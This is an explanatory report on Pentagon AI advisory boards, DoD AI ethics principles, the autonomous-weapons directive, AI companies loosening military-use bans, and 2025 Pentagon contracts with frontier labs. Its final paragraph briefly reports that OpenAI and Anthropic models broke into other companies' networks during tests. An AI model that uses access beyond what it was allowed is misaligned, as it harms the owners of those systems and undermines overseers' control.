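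### Two boards, one chairman

Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring business and technology leaders into the Pentagon, and made Schmidt its chairman. Early members included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, Marne Levine of Instagram and Milo Medin, a Google vice president. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson also served, and Michael Bloomberg later chaired the Board. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) lists large-scale cloud computing among the Board's recommendations that the Pentagon later adopted. In January 2025 the Board called for a bigger budget for the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms (Albon, *Trump’s Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*, 2025).

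Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a temporary body to advise both Congress and the President, and members of Congress chose most of its 15 commissioners. Schmidt also chaired this commission. His vice chairman was Bob Work, who had set up Project Maven while Deputy Secretary. Four other commissioners held senior posts at cloud computing companies that had pursued the JEDI contract: Andy Jassy at Amazon, Safra Catz at Oracle, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google.

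The Commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. It wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. It also proposed a new academy to train technical staff for the government. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that the United States could use them lawfully if a human commander authorised them, and that Russia and China would probably not keep to a treaty. But it wanted the United States to affirm that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons.

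### The AI principles, from draft to policy

The Pentagon's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board for AI principles in 2018, the year of the Maven protests. The Board's *AI Principles* says the request covered both combat and non-combat uses. The work took 15 months and mixed private deliberation with public meetings, according to Klare (2019) in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. The Board consulted officials, academics and companies, and took comments from the public. On 31 October 2019 it voted at a public meeting in Washington to recommend five principles and 12 supporting measures, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that the recommendations were not binding but predicted that the Pentagon would adopt many of them, which proved correct for the principles.

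In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted all five principles, as the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* reported, but it edited them.

| Principle | What the Board proposed | What the Pentagon adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People answer for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems | Staff answer for "development, deployment, and use" |
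| Equitable | "Avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand how the systems work | "Relevant personnel" understand how they work |
| Reliable | Test "safety, security, and robustness" within a defined domain | Test "safety, security, and effectiveness" within defined uses |
| Governable | Systems can avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and people or software can shut them off if they escalate | Systems can avoid "unintended consequences", and it is possible to "disengage or deactivate" them |

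The Pentagon made the text firmer by changing the Board's "should" to "will". "Relevant personnel" could include the soldier using a system as well as the engineers who built it. Promising to minimise bias is more honest than promising to avoid it, since no one knows how to remove it entirely. The loss of "outcomes" seems more serious to me. The Board's wording would have made explicit that an officer who follows every procedure in deploying a system may still have to explain why it hit the wrong building. The Pentagon also dropped the reference to escalation, a danger particular to war.

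The principles gave suppliers no role. Schmidt and his colleagues helped write them, but a company that thought the Pentagon was breaking them had no right to object or to see the evidence. With a usage policy, the customer at least promises the developer that it will comply.

The principles also depended on the continued support of the Pentagon's leaders. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which introduced the "any lawful use" requirement, has a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as Defense One (2026) reported. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon not to use models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interfered with objective answers. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed in the institute's *Tech leader* that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but asked what objectivity could mean when a model assesses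 an enemy's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense, the new version added the AI principles, a flowchart for approving new weapons and a working group to oversee the process.

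The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. In between are weapons that select their own targets while an operator watches and can stop them. The directive's central standard, in section 1.2.a, requires all of these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

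This standard applies to the weapon's design and does not require a person to approve each shot. Suppose a commander sends a drone into a valley for one hour to destroy any enemy tank it recognises. If she knows what is in the valley, and tests have shown how well the drone tells tanks from tractors, her decision to launch could supply the human judgment. The US government told United Nations talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible word, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. That flexibility makes sense for a ship's missile defences, which have only seconds to react, but it also makes it hard to prove that a particular weapon fails the standard.

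Beyond this loose standard, the directive requires rigorous testing of weapons and, for most autonomous ones, approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The Deputy Secretary can waive that review if the military need is urgent. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

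The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A language model that ranks possible targets for an officer would probably count as a system that is not a weapon, even if the officer approves nearly everything at the top of the list. This background helps explain why Anthropic later insisted on an exception for lethal autonomous warfare. A contract for any lawful use would leave the limit on autonomous weapons to the directive, which permits them after review and which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

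A rewrite of the directive is under way or already complete. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order set a 90-day deadline and called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted it. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The administration argues for speed, and slow approval does harm if an enemy fields better weapons first. But much of the 2023 text already explained how to get a weapon approved, and experts told Breaking Defense that the flowchart and clarifications were helpful.

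### Interests and openness

Critics objected that Schmidt was advising the government to spend more on a technology he was investing in. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and firms connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the Commission. It also reported that there was no sign he had broken ethics rules or the law.

Both findings can be true because the rules mainly stop an adviser from favouring one company, while the complaint was about the size of the whole market. If the government spends $32 billion a year on AI research, nearly every AI investor stands to benefit, and rules about individual purchases don't prevent that. Defenders of the boards reply that people who understand advanced AI tend to work for AI companies or own shares in them, so a board without such interests would know much less. I think this is a good reason to appoint these people,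 but not a reason to keep their financial disclosures confidential. Readers of the Commission's report could have weighed Schmidt's advice better with a list of his holdings.

The Commission also resisted opening its work to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it in 2019 for its records. In December of that year, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Commission was a government agency and had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee with a duty to hold open meetings. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the Commission was both, and so had that duty as well.

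In its favour, the Commission dealt with classified subjects, and it had published an interim report and held a public conference in November 2019. But a conference lets people hear conclusions, while the open-meeting rules exist so that they can watch members reach them. The Commission began holding public meetings online in the summer of 2020, less than a year before its final report.

### What AI professionals thought of Pentagon work

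Executives who joined these boards could not promise that their engineers would be willing to work on defence projects. The Maven protests had suggested a deep rift between tech workers and the Pentagon. To measure it, Aiken, Kagan and Page of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published a survey in 2020. It asked 160 AI professionals in US industry how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. Roughly three-quarters were positive or neutral, and about a quarter were negative. Respondents were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses. The survey's title contrasts one respondent's phrase, "cool projects", with another's, "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine".

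The survey's sample of 160 is small, and people who dislike the Pentagon may have been more or less likely than others to respond. But its broad result fits two other studies. Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to other military work, especially logistics. Horowitz, who later led the revision of Directive 3000.09, co-wrote the study. In 2022 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, surveyed software engineers at Silicon Valley firms and defence contractors, along with computer science graduates of leading universities. It found no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the military, though the Silicon Valley engineers were less comfortable with uses involving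 lethal force.

These results suggest that Google's employees, who had asked for a ban on all "warfare technology", took a stricter position than most of their profession. The respondents' objections were closer to the limit on weapons that Google adopted. All three surveys took place before chatbots were widely used and before the companies the respondents worked for became major suppliers of military AI.

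### The boards in 2025 and 2026

New administrations often clear out advisory boards. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's Defense Secretary, dismissed hundreds of board members in early 2021. In April 2025, after a 45-day review, Hegseth removed the members of the Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026). He left the board empty for more than a year.

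On 29 January 2026 he merged the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board, an older body known for technical studies, to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delays. The new chairman, Milan Nikolich, comes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a long-standing military research centre. The board's first tasks were the Pacific test range and the Pentagon's process for delivering software, neither of which resembled the work on the AI principles.

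No prominent executive of a frontier AI company appears among the 33 members that the Department of War announced, though the department did not list their employers. Many are retired officers or former officials, and some are investors, such as Shaun Maguire of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has backed both OpenAI and xAI.

Investors also sit on the Defense Policy Board. Hegseth appointed 15 new members in June 2026, including Marc Andreessen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). The UnPopulist's *Trump Toady Pete Hegseth Is Quietly Continuing to Refashion the Department* notes that Andreessen's venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril, all Pentagon contractors. Responsible Statecraft criticised the board more widely in its headline, *Half of new Pentagon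 advisory board works for military industry*. Andreessen's appointment is legal, according to The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*.

Frontier AI companies have instead relied on other routes, including reserve commissions for their executives, their own advisory councils, and the working group that OpenAI described in March 2026. An investor on a board may want AI companies to sell more to the Pentagon, but has less reason to defend a particular company's usage policy, especially if he also owns part of its rivals.

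Hegseth has kept creating boards. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced a Homeland Defense Board with Hegseth as chairman (Seck 2026, *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board*). In October it announced a committee on troops' health and performance.

The Pentagon has meanwhile made less information public about the office that puts AI into use. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its redesigned website names only two officials, Cameron Stanley and his deputy. Vincent asked Pentagon spokespeople who now runs the Maven programme, but they would not confirm a name (*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

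## 2024 to early 2025: companies lift their bans on military use

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened published rules that had kept their AI out of some or all military work. OpenAI and Google changed their rules for everyone. Anthropic and Meta kept their general bans but exempted parts of the US government.

| Company and date | Old ban | What replaced it | What stayed banned | Reason given |
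|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | "Weapons development" and "military and warfare" | A general rule against harming people | To "develop or use weapons", injure people or destroy property | Clarity, and room for work such as cyber defence |
| Anthropic, mid-2024 | Making weapons; tracking people without consent, including for "battlefield management" | Contracts with selected agencies, at first for foreign intelligence analysis | Design or use of weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations | Agencies' particular needs and legal powers |
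| Meta, November 2024 | Military, warfare and espionage uses of its Llama models | Permission for US agencies and their contractors | The same uses, for other users | National security, and an American standard for open-source AI |
| Google, February 2025 | Weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Human oversight, and a weighing of benefits against risks | No named military use; product terms still ban illegal use | Global competition, and support for national security |

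A rewrite of the usage policy removes the old ban for every customer, including foreign armed forces, and none of them has to ask before starting work the ban used to cover. An exception keeps the ban as the default but gives a chosen customer permission, usually in that customer's contract. The company can attach conditions and turn down other agencies that ask. But outsiders rarely see these contracts, so an exception can grow while the public policy stays the same, as happened at Anthropic.

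### OpenAI and the word "military"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "military and warfare" as one example. The revised policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept only weapons as an example, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). In the changelog to its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had made the policies "clearer" and added guidance for particular services.

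OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that a principle like "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He declined to say whether it covered all military use. In a later email he explained the change more specifically, saying that OpenAI wanted to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Verdict that it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" use covered such work. That ambiguity was a real problem, though OpenAI could have solved it with an exception for cyber defence.

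The new rule depends on what a user does with the model's output, while the old one also depended on whether the work was military. If a logistics officer asked ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries to an air base, the old ban would probably have covered the request, but the new rule hardly does, even if bombers burn the fuel. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that weapons cannot be separated from the command systems around them. She called it "disingenuous" to help build warfighting platforms while claiming not to be involved in weapons.

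Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI now stressed legality over safety even though language models still made too many errors for use in war. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, asked how the company would enforce such vague wording. In 2023 OpenAI had also declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban, and some military staff already seemed to be using customised versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

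The early projects OpenAI listed had little to do with combat. They included the DARPA work, administrative help for the US Agency for International Development, and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. In December 2024, OpenAI moved closer to combat by agreeing to work with the weapons maker Anduril on systems that detect and respond to attacking drones. This work fits a rule against developing weapons only if a system that destroys drones doesn't count as a weapon.

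### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, banned producing or designing weapons. It also let the company sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judged the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The company's announcement of the new policy, *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), covered elections, products for minors and biometric data but did not mention this clause.

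Anthropic then described its first exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover human trafficking or sabotage campaigns. The agencies could also use Claude to warn of possible military action, and Anthropic said these warnings would give diplomats time to prevent it. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with less strict safeguards than the tier above it.

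In *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic explained how it decides which agencies qualify. It considers whether the model suits the task, what the law allows the agency to do, what safeguards exist, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces, and whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic. Those conversations could partly make up for the company's inability to monitor a classified system, but only as far as officials are free to describe their work.

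Intelligence analysis is hard to separate from combat. A report that tanks are gathering near a border can help a diplomat, but it can also help a military planner choose where to bomb. Anthropic's ban on weapons use would cover a request to guide the bomb, but it is much less clear that it would cover the report.

The exceptions grew as the models improved. In October 2025 a person familiar with Anthropic's plans told Axios that the company intended to allow cyber operations with a human involved (*Scoop*, 2025). Claude would also be able to make recommendations about intelligence as well as analyse it, and produce material for war games and military training. Customers would get test environments for exploring future uses. By January 2026 the terms for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern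 District of California. The terms had consistently banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

### The route through Palantir and Amazon

Claude needed accredited hosting as well as permission to run on a classified network. On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced an arrangement with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir hosted Claude on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited for Impact Level 6, which covers information up to "secret", and built the model into its AI Platform. Analysts could then work in Palantir's software, which passed material to Claude and displayed the results.

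Few companies had that accreditation. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out that firms already familiar with the government's contracting rules had an advantage over newcomers. Working through Palantir let Anthropic take on secret work without first building its own classified service.

The arrangement also puts a second set of terms between the developer and the user, because Palantir agrees to Anthropic's usage policy and the agency agrees to Palantir's contract. If Anthropic bans a use, Palantir has to ban it in its own terms or keep it out of its product. Palantir can add restrictions, and the agency has its own rules, so an analyst has to follow all of them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now expressly covers people who use Claude through resellers or inside another company's product.

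This chain gives Anthropic another party that has promised to follow its rules. But if Palantir discovered a breach, it would have to choose between a supplier and an important customer, and might reasonably fear losing the customer more.

### Meta opens Llama to the Pentagon

Meta had a different problem, because anyone can download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. Its usual policy forbade military and warfare uses, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. In early November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and the companies supporting them.

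Clegg named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI, which prepares data and adapts models, was adjusting Llama to plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, Scale AI called its version Defense Llama. These uses went well beyond the intelligence analysis that Anthropic allowed at the time. Clegg wrote that countries were responsible for using AI ethically and lawfully, and he named no military use that Meta would refuse.

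Meta does not run the downloaded copies, so it cannot see or block requests made to them. Gizmodo noted that anyone with the models can essentially do what they like with them, and connected Meta's announcement to the Chinese military's use of Llama. The old ban therefore mostly restrained organisations that worry about breaking a licence, such as large American contractors, whose lawyers read such terms. Chinese military laboratories have little reason to care about the terms, so the ban Meta lifted for American users was probably holding back American forces more than Chinese ones.

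### Google removes its pledges

Google withdrew its 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, Google commits to "appropriate human oversight" and to procedures for keeping its work in line with what users want, social responsibility, and accepted principles of human rights and international law. The new principles do not list any applications that the company rules out.

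Google weakened its 2018 promise not to build technologies whose purpose contravened human rights principles, and now promises procedures meant to keep its work in line with them. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That seems too harsh, because Google also wrote that its work would stay consistent with international law. But outsiders can more easily judge whether a company has built a weapon than whether its internal procedures are adequate.

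Google kept its test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. That test now also applies to military projects that its pledges had ruled out.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote the announcement, according to The Decoder. In Google's *Responsible AI* they argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that "democracies should lead in AI development" amid global competition. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security, among other things. They did not mention weapons or surveillance.

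Matt Mahmoudi, in Amnesty International's *Global* (2025), called Google's decision to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance a "dangerous precedent" and warned that the company could now sell products for mass surveillance or for choosing targets faster. He asked Google to restore its commitments and governments to pass binding rules. Human Rights Watch, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, objected that armed forces already relied on incomplete or faulty data. In Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025), a Google worker said staff widely felt that the company should stay out of the "business of war".

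Google replied that it would respect international law and that its product terms still prohibited illegal use. This only partly answers the objections, because much of what armed forces do with weapons is legal, and the 2018 pledge had ruled out building weapons even for lawful use.

### Why the companies changed

Clegg and Google both cited international competition, and Clegg named China. He argued that some open-source standard would spread around the world, and that it should be American. But the United States was already competing with China over AI when Google made its pledges in 2018, and the Pentagon's leaders criticized the company over China a year later. Competition can therefore explain why the companies wanted to help, but not why they waited until 2024. Meta also had a more specific interest. Fortune (2024) read Clegg's post as trying to present Meta's version of open-source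 AI as the right one. If Chinese forces were using Llama, Meta had good reason to show Washington that American forces could benefit too.

A wish to please President Trump could explain only the last of the four changes, Google's. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google acted weeks after its chief executive attended Trump's inauguration. OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened their rules while Joe Biden was president, and Meta made its announcement just before the November 2024 election.

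The evidence that companies lifted their bans for revenue is mostly that contracts followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI could hardly have signed under its old ban. This sequence fits a commercial motive, but also a company that wanted to help the armed forces and took the usual payment. Licence fees are a poor explanation for Meta's policy change, because Meta gives Llama away.

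The companies may also have changed their minds about national security. They said much the same thing in public, that democracies need advanced AI to protect themselves, but a company can easily say this without believing it. Anthropic later provided stronger evidence of its own views when it gave up Pentagon business to keep two limits. A company interested only in revenue would probably have dropped them, so it is more believable, though not certain, that Anthropic also meant what it said about the benefits of intelligence work.

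The effect of rivals' moves is harder to establish. Anthropic announced the Palantir arrangement within days of Meta's post, but deals between three companies take longer than that to negotiate, so the arrangement was not a response to Meta. Google had more time to watch the others, and noted in its announcement that "numerous organizations and governments" were developing AI for fields including national security. As more rivals supply the armed forces, a company loses more business by keeping its ban, and the ban prevents less military use.

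Defence officials wanted the technology but had reservations. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, called AI key to the department's approach to innovation, but said most available systems were not "technically mature enough" to meet its ethical principles, The Intercept reported. The best evidence that a government project influenced a company's policy is OpenAI's planned work with DARPA, because Felix said OpenAI's policy rewrite was meant to make such discussions possible. None of the companies' announcements mentions an official asking for a ban to be lifted.

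### The policies in late 2026

Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended the permission beyond the United States that September. Meta also described work with Anduril on wearable devices for soldiers, in which it goes beyond supplying a model and helps develop the military product.

Google (2026) wrote in its annual responsibility report that the principles it updated in 2025 still guided its work. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, found that the clause on human oversight was still in place in July.

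Anthropic's general policy has become more detailed. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", mounting weapons on drones, and "battlefield management". These rules are strict for ordinary customers, but Anthropic has kept the 2024 clause on government contracts word for word, so the public policy does not show what a particular agency may do.

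OpenAI has also moved towards exceptions. By October 2025 its *Usage policies* (2025) required the company's approval for national security or intelligence uses. Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI by default bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones, but may grant approved partners exceptions case by case. Military customers therefore need permission again, which OpenAI is now willing to give.

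OpenAI limits that permission in a separate set of principles for national security partnerships. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, the evasion of legal oversight, or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". In its June reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said its policies had long barred automating high-stakes national security decisions without "appropriate human review".

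The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also uses the flexible word "appropriate", and OpenAI interprets it in a similar way. People need not approve every action a system takes, but they must make informed decisions about the kind of target and set limits on time and area. OpenAI does not rule out offensive operations or help with targeting, but promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process. It also rejects a firm line between offence and defence, because the same capability can serve either. For example, software that tracks an attacking drone could also help to guide one.

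## 2025: prototype contracts and the exchange of people

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It initially committed only about 1% of that money. The agreements also set up regular contact between the companies' staff and the officials deciding how the armed forces would adopt AI. Around the same time, the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, and Anthropic recruited former officials to advise it.

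### A ceiling of $200 million

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced all four awards on 14 July 2025, though OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and office work. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The office also hoped the companies would better understand national security problems.

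OpenAI described its agreement in gentler terms, giving as examples health care for service members and their families, data on procurement programmes, and cyber defence. It wrote that every use had to fit its usage policies. The Department of War's notice of the same award put "warfighting" first. The two descriptions are compatible because OpenAI's policy at the time banned uses involving weapons but no longer banned military work in general.

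The $200 million is a ceiling, the most that the Pentagon may spend under each agreement. The Pentagon is committed only to the money it obligates, or sets aside for a particular contract, and that may never come near the ceiling. According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, almost certainly the company through which xAI signed. It had obligated the same sum to OpenAI in June. Together, these awards committed just under $8 million of a possible $800 million. Headlines easily omit this distinction. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), a post by a Google vice president, uses the word "ceiling" only in the text.

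HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, shows that by the end of March 2026 OpenAI's total had grown by one dollar and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. OpenAI had by then agreed to put its models on classified networks, so either that expansion had not yet cost the Pentagon anything or the payments do not appear in this entry. The equivalent entry for Anthropic, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, dates from August 2025 and gives an end date of July 2027.

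In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, agreed to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's listing. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson pointed out that this was about 75% more than the Pentagon had obligated under the much better-known "$200 million" deal. He blamed the lack of attention partly on the contract being an other transaction agreement. These agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website, and the government has been moving the older database that did list them behind a login. Public figures for what the Pentagon pays AI companies are therefore best read as minimums. They are especially unreliable for Anthropic, because money it received through Palantir or Amazon would not normally appear under its own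 name.

Even the full $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, would have added only about 1% to Anthropic's yearly revenue. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that put the company's projected yearly revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025. The chance of a later production contract was a better commercial reason to sign.

xAI's award drew the most surprise. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that an update had recently caused xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk, who owned the company, had also quarrelled publicly with President Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Neither problem kept xAI out, and it received the same ceiling as Anthropic, which had built much of its reputation on safety.

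### What the two sides agreed to tell each other

The most detailed evidence about these agreements is more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the four original deals and some later amendments, and they describe a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale would involve.

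All four agreements provide for "information sharing". The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on "operational missions and threats". The briefings are meant to inform how the companies develop and release their technology. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, case studies of current or likely uses, and how they expect the technology to develop. They also give feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategies.

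Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to summarise intercepted radio messages. It could give the company sample messages with correct summaries to measure how often the model makes mistakes. An officer could then explain which mistakes matter most. For example, misspelling a village's name may be harmless, but confusing "leaving at dawn" with "left at dawn" may send a patrol to the wrong place. The company would adjust the model and test it again. The contracts call this "iterative refinement" and list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas for it.

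The other work in the agreements is mostly teaching and practice. Engineers and policy experts from each company take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do. Google agreed to run seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings take place in classified settings.

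Companies that give the Pentagon feedback on strategy play a role much like the Defense Innovation Board's, but under fewer rules. The open-meeting rules in the Federal Advisory Committee Act apply to committees, not suppliers. Ordinary federal purchasing rules try to stop a contractor from helping to define a requirement and then competing to fill it, but they do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements. The Pentagon can write similar terms into those agreements. A company that advises the Pentagon to adopt AI faster is recommending its own product, so the Pentagon needs someone else to check the advice, even if it is right.

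A right to give feedback also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The "any lawful use" requirement, for example, came six months after the awards, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have recommended it.

### What the released pages leave out

As the project grew after July 2025, the Pentagon ordered more from the companies, but the government blacked out the descriptions of these new deliverables, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality. The pages include one OpenAI amendment for work on classified networks, and The Intercept is still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. The status of some pages is also in dispute. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), both OpenAI and the Pentagon say that a clause asking for models with "minimal refusal rates" came from a draft.

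The contract text shows what the parties planned or, in some places, only what they permitted. It does not show whether a particular briefing took place, what a company learned from it, or whether any official changed a plan because of a company's feedback. The four companies also accepted much of the same standard wording, so it is a poor guide to how much each of them did.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told The Intercept that the documents showed engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also argued that the companies had announced red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems", which casts doubt on those limits.

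Her point about closeness is well supported, but her point about red lines is weaker, at least for Anthropic. "Autonomous systems" can mean a drone that chooses its own target or software that isolates an infected computer without waiting for a technician. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work had always contained its two limits, including when the company signed in July 2025.

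More disclosure would settle some of these arguments. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has complained that even basic facts remain hidden about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the Pentagon that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" in its newer agreements (Warren, 2026). A list of missions could help an enemy, so there is a case for keeping it secret, but it is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing which uses a contract forbids.

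### Who should forecast the risks

The agreements also require "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what could go wrong with their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies have a "clear vision of the next wave" of AI development. The Pentagon wanted to avoid "strategic surprise", such as an enemy using a model to break into military networks before the Pentagon knew the model could do it.

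AI companies know things about their models that nobody else does. A developer may test a model for months before release, and officials can only guess at the results until the company shares them. In a report on how the government should prepare for AI, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is "playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025). The think tank's chief executive, Richard Fontaine, sits on the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, so it is not entirely detached from the subject, but few people in the field would dispute the finding. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued for "more bridges" between the government and frontier companies, although it described trust between them as low.

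Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the arrangement is dangerous. She told The Intercept that the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. A forecast that China is about to overtake the United States, for example, is also an argument for buying more American AI. Khlaaf called self-reporting a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. She also questioned the companies' competence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

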